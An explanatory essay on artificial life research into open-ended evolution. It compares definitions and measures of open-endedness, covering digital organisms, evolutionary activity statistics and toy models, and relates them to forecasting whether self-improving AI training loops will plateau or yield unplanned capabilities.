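# What artificial life experiments on open-endedness show about unexpected capabilities

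## Digital organisms, AI training loops and the question they share

Artificial life is the study of living systems by building lifelike ones in software, hardware or chemicals. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run populations of *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time. They have watched these populations for signs of *open-endedness*, the continuing production of novelty without settling into a final state. Life on Earth appears to be open-ended, but in most populations of digital organisms novelty has levelled off.

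AI developers now run broadly similar processes. A system produces variants of itself, or new tasks for itself, an automatic test sorts the results, and the next round starts from whatever passed. Forecasters want to know how far such processes can go and what they will produce along the way. Artificial life researchers have run experiments on nearly the same question for about three decades, in systems simple enough that they can save every program and restart a run from any point.

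### A program that copies itself with errors

Imagine a computer memory that holds a single program of five instructions:

1. Reserve a block of memory as long as this program.
2. Copy the next instruction into the block.
3. If any instruction is still uncopied, go back to line 2.
4. Do nothing.
5. Start the block running as a new program, then return to line 1.

This list of instructions is the program's *genome*. One round of copying takes thirteen steps, because lines 2 and 3 run five times each and the other three lines run once each. After thirteen steps there are two programs, after twenty-six there are four, and the memory soon fills. From then on the computer deletes the oldest programs to make room for new ones.

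Copying occasionally produces a *mutation*, an error that replaces, drops or inserts an instruction. If the copier skips line 4, the offspring has four instructions and needs only ten steps per round. In 130 steps, with unlimited memory, one five-line program would grow into 1,024 and one four-line program into 8,192. When memory is full, the short programs replace the long ones. All three ingredients of evolution are present: the programs differ (variation), short programs have short offspring (inheritance), and short programs leave more copies without anyone judging them (selection). A program's *fitness* is the rate at which it leaves working copies, compared with its rivals.

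If a different error replaces line 5 with "do nothing", the program never starts its copies and leaves no descendants. If line 4 becomes "set the spare number to zero", the round still takes thirteen steps, so the mutation is neutral. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes the same mix in Avida, the most widely used software for such experiments. Some mutations make no difference, most of the rest slow or destroy copying, and a few help. In ordinary software, almost any random edit would stop the program from running. Designers of digital organisms avoid this by using instruction sets in which any order of instructions is valid, though it may be useless, according to *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*.

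The *environment* is everything outside the genome that affects copying, including any rewards the experimenter gives. Suppose the experimenter gives extra processor time to any program that reads two numbers and outputs their sum. A mutant whose line 4 does this has gained a *capability*, something it can reliably do. (In a real system, this would take several instructions working together.) Capability and fitness can change independently. Dropping line 4 raised fitness but added no capability, while a program that gains the ability to add numbers in an environment that doesn't reward sums has a new capability but no extra fitness. Fitness scores are therefore poor evidence of whether new capabilities have appeared, whether the scores rise or stay flat.

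A *run* is the history of one population from its start to the moment the experimenter stops it. A *replicate run* repeats it under the same settings with different random errors. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, show why one run is not enough. Their Avida genomes had 100 instructions from an alphabet of 26, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>141</sup> genomes. They looked for nine logic operations, so a program could have any of 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 sets of capabilities, counting the empty set. They drew about 1.5 billion genomes at random to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of the 1,000 could perform any of the operations. They then evolved a population from each of the 1,000 under selection for the operations. The populations found all 512 sets, but two of the sets turned up in only one population. Anyone who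 had run a single population would almost certainly have missed those two and might have concluded that evolution in Avida could not reach them. Because the populations had different ancestors, the result does not separate the role of chance in the starting genome from its role in later mutations.

### Change, novelty and capability

A long run can stop changing, and this happens quickly in the five-line world without rewards. Once the four-line copier has taken over, every further error either breaks it or makes it longer, so the same genome fills the memory from then on, apart from a few short-lived mutants.

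During a run, a population can also rewrite much of its code without gaining new capabilities. Fortuna and colleagues found genomes that differed at all 100 positions and still had exactly the same capabilities. They also followed chains of a thousand mutational steps, each of which left a program's capabilities intact. Counting new genomes can therefore overstate how many new capabilities have evolved.

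A run can also keep adding capabilities, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether evolution in a computer can be endless. This is much harder to achieve than novelty, which requires only a form that the run has not produced before. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) discusses a very simple model by Arend Hintze that generates new entities without end. The entities differ from one another but are statistically much the same, and nothing about their shape, movement or function is new. The paper also reports a stricter notion from biology, in which an innovation is a novelty that changes a trait qualitatively and has positive fitness. The fitness condition hinders AI forecasting, since a dangerous or useful ability matters whether or not anything rewarded it.

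A *plateau* is a lasting state in which a system keeps changing, sometimes a great deal, but adds no new kinds of capability. The thousand Avida populations came close to a plateau. After a million updates (in one update, a program executes about 30 instructions on average), the number of capability sets each population had found was no longer rising, and the researchers ended the runs. Two sets each appeared in just one population, so at most one population can have found all 512, and at least 999 levelled off below that maximum. The experimenters set this maximum by testing for only nine operations, so any other operation a program learned would not have been counted.

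### How endless novelty became a central problem

The goal of open-ended evolution is older than the field of artificial life. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (2014) dates the first formal artificial life model to 1951, when the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying pattern on a grid of cells that he intended to be capable of open-ended evolution. Artificial life became a field in September 1987, when Christopher Langton, who coined the name, brought 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, anthropologists and others to a workshop in Los Alamos. Langton wanted a science of life as it could be in any setting, not just the one example biologists have.

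According to Packard and colleagues, the field made explaining life's inventiveness a central concern because the variety of living forms is the feature that most strongly separates life from non-life. The disappointing results of early experiments were a second reason. In Tierra, the first system in which self-copying programs evolved in an interesting way, parasites appeared, then hosts that resisted them, then new parasites. But Bedau's 2003 review, *Artificial life*, reported that significant change "eventually peters out".

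In *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (2000), Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues listed fourteen challenges, modelled on David Hilbert's list of problems in mathematics. The sixth was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life, and a key part of it was whether digital systems have the same potential for innovation as physical ones. They wrote that many researchers believed digital life fell far short. Whether these experiments are about evolution at all is a separate question. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* argues that they are actual instances of evolution on an artificial substrate, since the programs vary, inherit and undergo selection. The argument is a good one, but it does not show how far evolution on that substrate can go.

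Researchers agreed on the goal but not on what would count as reaching it. In *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), a report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues called understanding open-ended evolution a "holy grail" of the field and found little consensus on definitions or measures. Stanley, Lehman and Soros tried to interest a wider public in *Open-endedness* (2017), comparing life on Earth to a single run of a single algorithm that has never finished. By contrast, they wrote, even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, which imitate evolution to solve problems, "run out of steam pretty fast".

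### AI processes of the same shape

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to reward. For language models, the reward often comes from a *verifier*, an automatic check of whether a proposed solution works. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that this signal is often only pass or fail. Developers have begun to let models write the tasks as well. According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a generated task is useful if it is valid and the model in training sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) builds this criterion into a game between a proposer and a solver. The proposer invents a task and attempts it, and the recorded end state becomes the solver's goal. The difficulty part of the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, so the proposer must find harder tasks as the solver improves.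 This is a form of self-play, in which a system trains against itself or its earlier versions. Self-play produced superhuman Go and chess programs in the 2010s. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that difficulty is relative to a model that is itself changing, so different stages of training share no fixed scale. A solver that succeeds half the time in every round may be gaining abilities quickly or not at all.

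Other processes change programs rather than train on tasks. In evolutionary search with language models, a model rewrites existing programs, replacing random copying errors as the source of variation. A test scores the results, and the search continues from the promising ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this work back to artificial life. The program being rewritten can also be an AI agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into a model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, and either part can change. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, the model stays frozen while the agent edits its own code, including the code that decides how to edit. The system stores the variants in an *archive*, a collection of past agents from which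 the search can branch again. Keeping old agents is useful because, as *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues, a system that improves along a single chain explores few directions. A process of this kind is a *self-improvement loop*, in which an AI system's outputs change its own code, data or training, and the changed system continues the process.

The vocabulary of evolution applies fairly well to AI training loops. Edited code or updated model weights supply the variation, each round inherits from an earlier one, and the verifier or benchmark provides the selection. Variation is the weakest match, because an Avida mutation inserts an instruction at random, whereas a language model draws on a great deal of human knowledge when it proposes changes.

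### Two inferences

Current evidence neither contradicts nor supports the prediction that AI training loops will level off. The prediction rests on the fact that nearly all digital evolution has reached a plateau and that AI loops also run on variation and selection. Zhang and colleagues say that their results come from fixed sets of tasks and fixed evaluations and do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the field: systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but nobody has shown reliable acceleration. Neither finding is evidence of a plateau, because a short experiment that is still improving when the budget ends looks the same whether a ceiling is near or far off.

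ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading laboratories expect autonomous improvement soon rather than a plateau, and some figures support that expectation. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical commentary, cites a claim by the AI developer Anthropic that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. These figures describe people working with AI, so they are only indirect evidence about a loop that runs by itself. Whether the artificial life results apply to such a loop depends on what caused the earlier plateaus. A loop that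 writes its own tasks may avoid a plateau if the programs stopped producing anything new because their worlds were small and their rewards few. But if the cause lies deeper, in variation and selection themselves, a better source of mutations will only delay the plateau.

AI training loops will produce abilities that nobody foresaw, because they search in a similar way to evolution in computers, which has repeatedly produced behaviour that its designers did not ask for. This claim concerns *unplanned capabilities*, those that the designers neither explicitly rewarded nor expected. If an experimenter rewards addition, a program that learns to add does not have an unplanned capability, however ingenious its method. It would have one if addition were neither rewarded nor expected. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of societies of language-model agents, gives a general reason to expect such cases: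 open-ended systems generate novelty along dimensions that researchers cannot fully anticipate, while most measures require them to choose the dimensions beforehand.

The two inferences can both be true. A loop might produce several unexpected abilities and then level off permanently, or it might improve for years only at what its designers rewarded. Forecasting a plateau therefore doesn't rule out unexpected abilities before it, and past surprises are not evidence that more will follow.

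## What counts as open-ended

Researchers disagree about what counts as open-ended evolution, so whether a run has levelled off depends on the definition used. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) compare several older definitions in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (1995) required only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in a realistic population. Tim Taylor (1999) required components that keep evolving new forms rather than "grinding to a halt" at a stable position. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) required a system whose complexity could increase indefinitely.

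Four test cases bring out the differences between such definitions:

- A random string generator prints 100 random bits at every step, regardless of what it printed before.
- A counter prints 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- A game-playing program learns Go by playing against itself and keeps beating its earlier versions.
- The biosphere is all life on Earth, more than 3.5 billion years into its only run.

A definition that counts the generator or the counter as open-ended is probably too loose, and one that excludes the biosphere is too strict. Whether the Go program should count is disputed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's criterion is too loose by this standard, because the generator easily meets it with 2<sup>100</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

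### Lists of hallmarks

The York workshop decided against a single definition. In their report on it, Taylor and colleagues separated the *hallmarks* of open-endedness, which an observer can see, from the mechanisms that might cause them, and listed two families of hallmarks:

1. Ongoing adaptive novelty. This covers new adaptations, new kinds of entities, improvements in the ability to evolve, and *major transitions*, in which independent reproducers become parts of a larger one, as cells did in animals.
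2. Ongoing growth of complexity, either in the most complex entities or in the interactions between entities.

Each hallmark indicates a different kind of open-endedness, and a system may show one without the others. To count as open-ended, a system has to keep showing a hallmark, so a single new adaptation or major transition is not enough.

The word "adaptive" excludes the generator and the counter, because nothing selects among their outputs. But a process much like the counter would still qualify. Alastair Channon pointed out at York that variable-length strings would keep evolving new adaptations forever in an environment that favours longer strings. He therefore wanted to also require a sustained rise in accumulated adaptive success, which researchers estimate from how long inherited components persist.

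Packard and colleagues later reduced the York list to four "Tokyo categories", named after another workshop. A system belongs to one of them if it keeps generating interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, improvements in the ability to evolve, major transitions, or *semantic evolution*, meaning changes in what things signify to one another. Their example is how the meanings of keywords in patents change over time. The word "interesting" excludes the generator and the counter, but Packard and colleagues admit it makes the category vague and subjective. One study of patents used a measurable substitute, counting a new cluster of inventions as interesting if a learning algorithm, running alongside the data, found it statistically significant.

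The Go program probably belongs in the first Tokyo category, where Packard and colleagues put two models in which populations compete by playing games and evolve more complex strategies. The biosphere belongs there too, because it produces new species and adaptations. It is less clear whether the biosphere also qualifies through major transitions, since Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought there might be no more of them.

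*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now largely agree on the hallmarks of open-endedness but agree less on what produces them.

### New compared with what?

Something can only be new by comparison with something else. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, made the comparison explicit. An observer describes a system with a *model*, which lists the types of things in it and their variables. The concepts available for building such models form a *meta-model*. There are then three kinds of novelty:

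- *Variation* fits the existing model. A finch's beak grows, or a variable x goes from 4 to 5.
- *Innovation* changes the model but needs no new concepts. An ecosystem gains a species, or an economy gains a product.
- *Emergence* changes the meta-model. Single-celled organisms form the first multicellular one, and the observer needs a new level of organisation to describe it.

By this definition, a system is open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation doesn't count, because every dynamical system, including a car, produces it.

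The counter fails because Banzhaf and colleagues use its step from 4 to 5 as their example of variation. The generator also fails, because its strings differ only in the values of the same 100 bits. But these results depend on the observer's model. If the model capped x at one million, passing the cap would be an innovation, and an observer who kept raising the cap a little could record innovations indefinitely. The Go program is a more realistic example of this problem. Everything it learns is variation if the model describes a player as a setting of a fixed set of network weights, but each new strategy is an innovation if the model lists known strategies.

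Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, renames the three kinds of novelty exploratory, expansive and transformational. Among simulated creatures, a new limb length would be exploratory, legs would be expansive if the creatures had only slithered before, and flight would be transformational if they had only moved on the ground. Taylor also makes two substantive changes. The first is to judge novelty against the model in use when the system started, so later novelties of the same kind are still classified the same way. The second is to count a continuing supply of adaptive exploratory novelties as open-endedness, because even a fixed space of possibilities may be too large for evolution to visit in the lifetime of the universe. The Go program therefore qualifies as open-ended in the exploratory sense if we treat its successive versions as organisms. The generator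 and the counter still don't qualify, because their outputs are not adaptive.

Taylor's argument uses Banzhaf and colleagues' distinction between *theoretical* open-endedness, which never stops, and *effective* open-endedness, which lasts long enough to matter. In a finite universe, only the effective kind may be possible. Emergence uses up resources especially fast. If every entity consists of 100 entities from the level below, an entity five levels up contains 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, basic units. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore say only that life has been open-ended so far.

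### Finite systems and recurrence

Every computer is finite, and a closed, deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually return to a state it has already visited and repeat itself from then on. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) based a definition on this limit, which they call the *Poincaré recurrence time*, t<sub>P</sub>. For a row of w cells that each hold 0 or 1, t<sub>P</sub> = 2<sup>w</sup> steps, so three cells must repeat within 8 steps. A hundred cells, updated a billion times a second, could run for about 40 trillion years before repeating, so in practice recurrence is rarely the reason novelty stops.

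Adams and colleagues divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can alter the rule the organism follows. They require two things of the organism:

- *Unbounded evolution*: its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, does not repeat within the t<sub>P</sub> of an equivalent isolated system.
- *Innovation*: its sequence of states is not one that an isolated system with a fixed rule could produce.

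The paper's example has six states, so t<sub>P</sub> = 6, and an environment that switches between two rules. One run goes 3, 5, 6, 4, 1, 5, 6, 4, 1, ... Neither rule alone would produce it, so it is innovative, but it repeats too soon to be unbounded. Another run goes 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2 before it settles into the loop 5, 6, 4, 1. It counts as both innovative and unbounded even though it repeats forever from its eighth state on, so "unbounded" is a much stronger word than the definition supports.

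A 100-bit counter passes through all 2<sup>100</sup> of its states and returns to the start after exactly t<sub>P</sub> steps. Although no closed system of its size can run longer without repeating, the counter is still not open-ended. With unlimited memory it would never repeat, but it would not be innovative because it would follow one fixed rule.

Read literally, the definition counts the random generator as open-ended, as long as its bits come from an outside source. In a run longer than t<sub>P</sub>, some string must appear twice, and what follows it will almost certainly differ the second time, which could not happen under a fixed rule. Adams and colleagues remark that a random system may still repeat approximately, but neither condition excludes random systems.

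The Go program must eventually repeat itself if it plays alone in a closed computer, but it might meet the definition if outside opponents kept changing how it plays. Nobody can observe t<sub>P</sub> for the biosphere, which could exceed the age of the universe, so Adams and colleagues propose innovation as a stand-in.

### An observer who keeps learning

The definition most at home in AI research replaces the model with a learner. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, programs or successive versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first t artefacts predicts artefact number T, and ℓ(t, T) measures the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold, where E stands for the average over chance:

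- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, a system is open-ended if, however much an observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come, and if seeing more always makes any given future artefact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues concede that "always" is strict, and suggest a weaker version in which more history seldom makes prediction worse.

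The random generator fails on novelty because once the observer has learned that every bit is random, all later strings are equally hard to predict. A television that switched at random between unrelated kinds of noise would fail on learnability, because seeing the earlier channels would not help the observer predict the next one.

Whether the counter is open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who has spotted the rule predicts every number without error, so nothing is novel to them. Another observer might always guess that future numbers will equal the last one seen. Their error is T − t, which grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so both conditions hold and the counter is open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions approach those of an ideal method of inference.

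Choosing a good observer does not remove every such case. A random walk starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at random at each step. The best forecast at step t of its position at a later step T is its current position, and the expected squared error of that forecast is again T − t. A random walk therefore satisfies both formulas even for a perfect forecaster, although its moves are pure noise. Hughes and colleagues say that subtracting an estimate of irreducible randomness from the error may be useful in practice. This would exclude the random walk, but it is not part of the formulas.

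Hughes and colleagues' main example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its successive versions kept surprising experts, and experts who studied its play improved their results against it. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find no version novel, and an average player would at some point find the program too strange to learn from. AlphaGo also can't produce novelty forever, because Go has a finite number of positions. The paper therefore calls a system *finitely* open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to some time horizon. For AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, the paper puts this horizon at about a month of training, because the agent's novelty then began to level off.

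Biological evolution counts as open-ended for a suitable observer, although nobody has checked the inequalities against the fossil record.

### Reward that takes ever more information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to Hughes and colleagues' definition because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their own definition ties open-endedness to performance. They work with *bandits*, the simplest setting for learning from reward, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward without knowing beforehand which actions give the highest average reward.

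Their definition uses the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ, written B<sub>ρ</sub>, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn ρ on average. Formally, B<sub>ρ</sub> is the smallest mutual information I(θ; A) between the unknown facts θ and an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

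Unlimited reward is not enough to make an environment open-ended. Suppose an agent can print any number and earns that number as its reward. The reward has no upper limit, but it is known in advance that larger numbers earn more, so every level of reward has a bit-equivalent of zero. Conversely, Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment with limited rewards can be open-ended.

They also prove that no environment with a finite number of actions qualifies, because specifying one of a thousand actions, for example, never takes more than about ten bits. If each complete way of playing Go counts as one action, the number of actions is finite, so Go is not open-ended, though the limit may lie far beyond any training budget. The random generator also fails to qualify when the task is to guess its next string, because no amount of experience helps.

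One environment that qualifies has an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, on average −1, and the agent's reward is the sum of the values of the switches it turns on. Roughly one switch in six has a positive value, so the agent can always increase its reward, but only by learning which further switches are positive. Its reward levels off if it considers only the first hundred switches, but not if it expands the range it considers at a suitable pace. The definition does not yet cover environments that change or that have a memory of past actions, so it can't yet be used to judge whether the biosphere is open-ended.

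### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Random strings | Counter | Go program | Biosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues: ongoing new adaptations | No | No, unless selection favours larger numbers | Yes, if its versions count as organisms | Yes |
| Packard and colleagues: interesting new kinds | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Banzhaf and colleagues: innovation or emergence | No | No, if the model sets no cap | Depends on the model | Yes, so far |
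| Taylor: adaptive novelty, including exploratory | No | No | Yes, if its versions count as organisms | Yes |
| Adams and colleagues: unbounded and innovative | Yes, if the bits come from outside | No | Possibly, with outside opponents | Presumably, but untestable |
| Hughes and colleagues: novel and learnable | No | Only for an observer who misses the rule | Yes for experts, no for a perfect player | Yes, for a suitable observer |
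| Zhu and Van Roy: ever more useful information | No | No | No | Not covered |

The definitions differ most on the Go program, which is also the case most like an AI training loop with a fixed test. A loop that improved at one kind of task for ten years could be open-ended for its human observers throughout. By Zhu and Van Roy's definition, it would have been bounded from the start if the task allowed only a finite number of strategies. If a plateau means that no new kinds of capability appear, the loop might have been on a plateau the whole time. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same behaviour from such a loop and still disagree about whether it will level off.

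### Complexity and capability are separate questions

Banzhaf and colleagues suggest that a continual rise in complexity is sufficient but not necessary for open-endedness. It is sufficient only if the measure of complexity discounts randomness. If complexity instead means the length of the shortest complete description, a program that adds one random bit to a string at every step will produce ever more complex strings, but few people would call the program open-ended.

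Open-endedness can also continue without growing complexity, as it would in an ecosystem that kept replacing old species with new ones no more complex than the old. A major evolutionary step can even make the organisms involved simpler. For example, bacteria that come to live permanently inside a larger host may lose much of their complexity. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, accordingly look for continuing novelty, whether or not complexity grows. Channon pointed out at York that the two should be kept separate because researchers can't ask whether open-endedness causes growing complexity if the definition already includes it.

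Becoming more capable is also different from being open-ended. The Go program improves while its rules, its goal and its space of moves stay fixed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) draws a general distinction between solving problems within a given frame and changing the frame, for example by inventing a concept that makes new problems solvable. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes the same distinction between growing more capable within a fixed language and constructing a new one. Most AI benchmarks fix the task, the form of an answer and the standard of success, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a system can change the frame.

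Cao and Yang also propose a test for a useful new concept. It must shorten the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than its definition adds, and make it possible to solve some problems that previously took too many resources. They acknowledge that machines already do this in a limited way. The program DreamCoder, for instance, turned recurring pieces of code into reusable functions and solved later tasks with them, although people supplied the tasks and the means of checking the answers.

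Zhu and Van Roy raise the reverse case as an objection to Hughes and colleagues. They argue that an agent's behaviour may stay novel and learnable while its performance does not improve.

Anyone forecasting that training loops will level off has to specify whether novelty, complexity or capability will stop growing. That choice doesn't affect a forecast of unplanned capabilities, since they can also appear in a system that later levels off.

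## Measuring whether innovation continues

Artificial life researchers have mostly tested for continuing innovation by measuring how long inherited components last in a population. A component can be a gene, a whole genome or a species, depending on what the researcher tracks. Natural selection tends to remove useless components, so one that lasts has probably been helping its carriers. If a population keeps gaining new components that last, it is still adapting.

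Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, introduced this approach with simulated "bugs" that search for food on a grid. A bug's genome has 1,024 genes, each a rule for how far and in which direction to move when the bug senses a particular pattern of food. Every move uses energy, so a rule that bugs keep using for generations must bring in more energy than it uses. Bedau and Packard looked for new genes that stayed in use. Neither newness nor survival alone is good evidence of adaptation, because most new genes may be useless and unused genes can survive for a long time.

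Later studies mostly replaced use with age, which researchers can measure in almost any system, including the fossil record. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave each component a counter that goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. The value of the counter is the component's *activity*. When a component dies out, its activity becomes zero. The paper uses four statistics:

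- *Diversity*, D, is the number of components present.
- *Total activity* is the sum of their counters.
- *Mean activity* is total activity divided by D.
- *New activity* is the sum of only those counters that lie within a chosen window, divided by D.

Suppose that at time 4 a population has three components, with ages 4, 3 and 1. Then D is 3, total activity is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and mean activity is 8/3, or about 2.67. If the window runs from 2 to 3, it excludes the component of age 1, which has not lasted long enough to count, and the component of age 4, which is too old to be new. Only the component of age 3 remains, so new activity is 3/3 = 1.

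If nothing dies and nothing new arrives, the ages at time 7 are 7, 6 and 4. Mean activity has risen to 5.67, but new activity has fallen to zero. A rising mean is therefore not enough to show that innovation continues, and Bedau and colleagues also require new activity to stay above zero.

### A control run without selection

Some components last only by luck. To estimate how long luck alone can preserve them, researchers run a *neutral shadow* alongside the real population. Whenever an organism in the real population reproduces, a randomly chosen member of the shadow does too, and whenever an organism in the real population dies, a random member of the shadow also dies. Mutations occur at the same rate in both. Because the shadow's members are chosen at random to reproduce or die, being useful does not help a component last there.

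The shadow also sets the window for new activity. Bedau and colleagues plotted how often each activity value occurred in the real run and in the shadow. High values were relatively more common in the real run, where selection preserved well-adapted components, and low values were relatively more common in the shadow. Where the two curves cross, a component is equally likely to have come from either run, and the window is a narrow band around that point. In one run, the curves crossed at an activity of 210,000, and the window went from 170,000 to 250,000.

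### Echo and the fossil record

The run came from Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters in their genomes. Bedau and colleagues considered Echo an especially promising candidate for complex adaptation. They tracked whole genomes and varied the mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and a tax on the agents' resources.

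For comparison they used two catalogues of fossils, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Since nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, they assumed that any family that left fossils had been well adapted. They then sorted the results into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
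| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All of Echo's shadows, and Echo at extreme mutation rates or with little interaction and low tax |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and higher tax |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil families |

Echo never reached class 3, and it behaved just like its shadow when the mutation rate was close to zero or one. A single genome filled the population almost all the time when the rate was close to zero, while at rates close to one, nearly every child had a new genome and no adaptation could spread.

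Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast between fossils and two simpler simulations in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997). One of the simulations, Evita, contained self-copying programs that could improve only by copying themselves faster. Most of the gains came at the start. Activity still peaked occasionally after that as new genomes became established, but those genomes only matched the copying speed of their rivals, which was enough for them to last. A new component can therefore persist far longer than expected by chance without adding anything to what the population can do.

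### "Unbounded" means at least linear growth

In an appendix, Bedau and colleagues call a quantity f(t) unbounded if its record high grows at least in proportion to time. Formally, the limit of sup f(t)/t as t goes to infinity must be greater than zero, where sup f(t) is the highest value the quantity has reached so far.

Mean activity can't grow faster than linearly, since no component can age by more than one step per time step. For diversity, requiring linear growth is much stricter than the word "unbounded" suggests. If diversity grows as the square root of time, the population has 1,000 components after a million steps and a million after a trillion, and it will eventually exceed any number. But √t/t shrinks towards zero, so its diversity counts as bounded even though it never stops growing.

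A finite run can't show where a curve would end up if the run continued forever. In practice, most researchers look at a graph and judge whether the curve is flattening. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) warns that this can mislead. It recommends fitting mathematical models to the data and classifying the curve by the limit of the best-fitting model, as biologists have done for the fitness of bacteria in a long-running experiment. This is more systematic, but two models that fit a short run equally well can predict different outcomes after it ends.

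The fossil record is also skewed because recent rocks supply more fossils than old ones. This bias, known as the "pull of the present", would make diversity appear to rise towards today even if it had been constant.

Some of the real increase may also come from the break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea, whose effect Standish estimates in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (2000). If the number of species on a landmass grows as its area to the power 0.3, six isolated continents, each a sixth of Pangaea's size, would together support 6 × (1/6)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 3.5, times as many species as Pangaea. Standish calls the calculation rough but thinks the break-up accounts for a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago.

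Life may also be at an earlier stage than the simulations. In their 1997 comparison, Bedau and colleagues noted that the fossil curve resembled the early phase of one of their artificial systems, before it levelled off. They doubted that larger or longer simulations would look different, but fossils alone cannot show whether life's curve will level off too. The evidence that life has shown unbounded activity is therefore weaker than the table suggests, and weaker than the evidence that Echo levelled off, for which the researchers had complete records and a control.

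### Toy models that pass

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley set out to build the simplest system that would reach class 3. His four "Urmodels" all start with one species on a 256 × 256 grid. Each species is a string of 32 bits, and each run ends before the grid fills up.

In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty squares and mutate without selection. Diversity rises exactly as it does in the shadow. In Urmodel 2, selection favours species that differ from their neighbours, and new activity slowly falls towards zero.

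In Urmodel 3, each square contains a "host", a fixed string of bits, and a parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's. Diversity and mean activity kept rising, and new activity stayed positive, so Maley placed the model in the unbounded class. Urmodel 4 also reached the unbounded class. In that model the hosts evolve too, and their fitness depends on not matching the parasites.

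Maley concluded from this result that open-endedness must require more than unbounded activity. The grid supplies all the niches in Urmodel 3, and nothing the model produces is surprising. A perfect parasite matches all 32 bits of its host, so anyone can write it down before the run begins. Maley suggested also requiring that the most complex organisms keep getting more complex.

Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), rejects the passing results for both Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined only their early growth. Maley had acknowledged the shortfall in Urmodel 3 but saw no reason its new activity would not overtake the shadow's if the system kept growing. Maley also defended stopping early, arguing that life on Earth is probably still far from its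 own limits.

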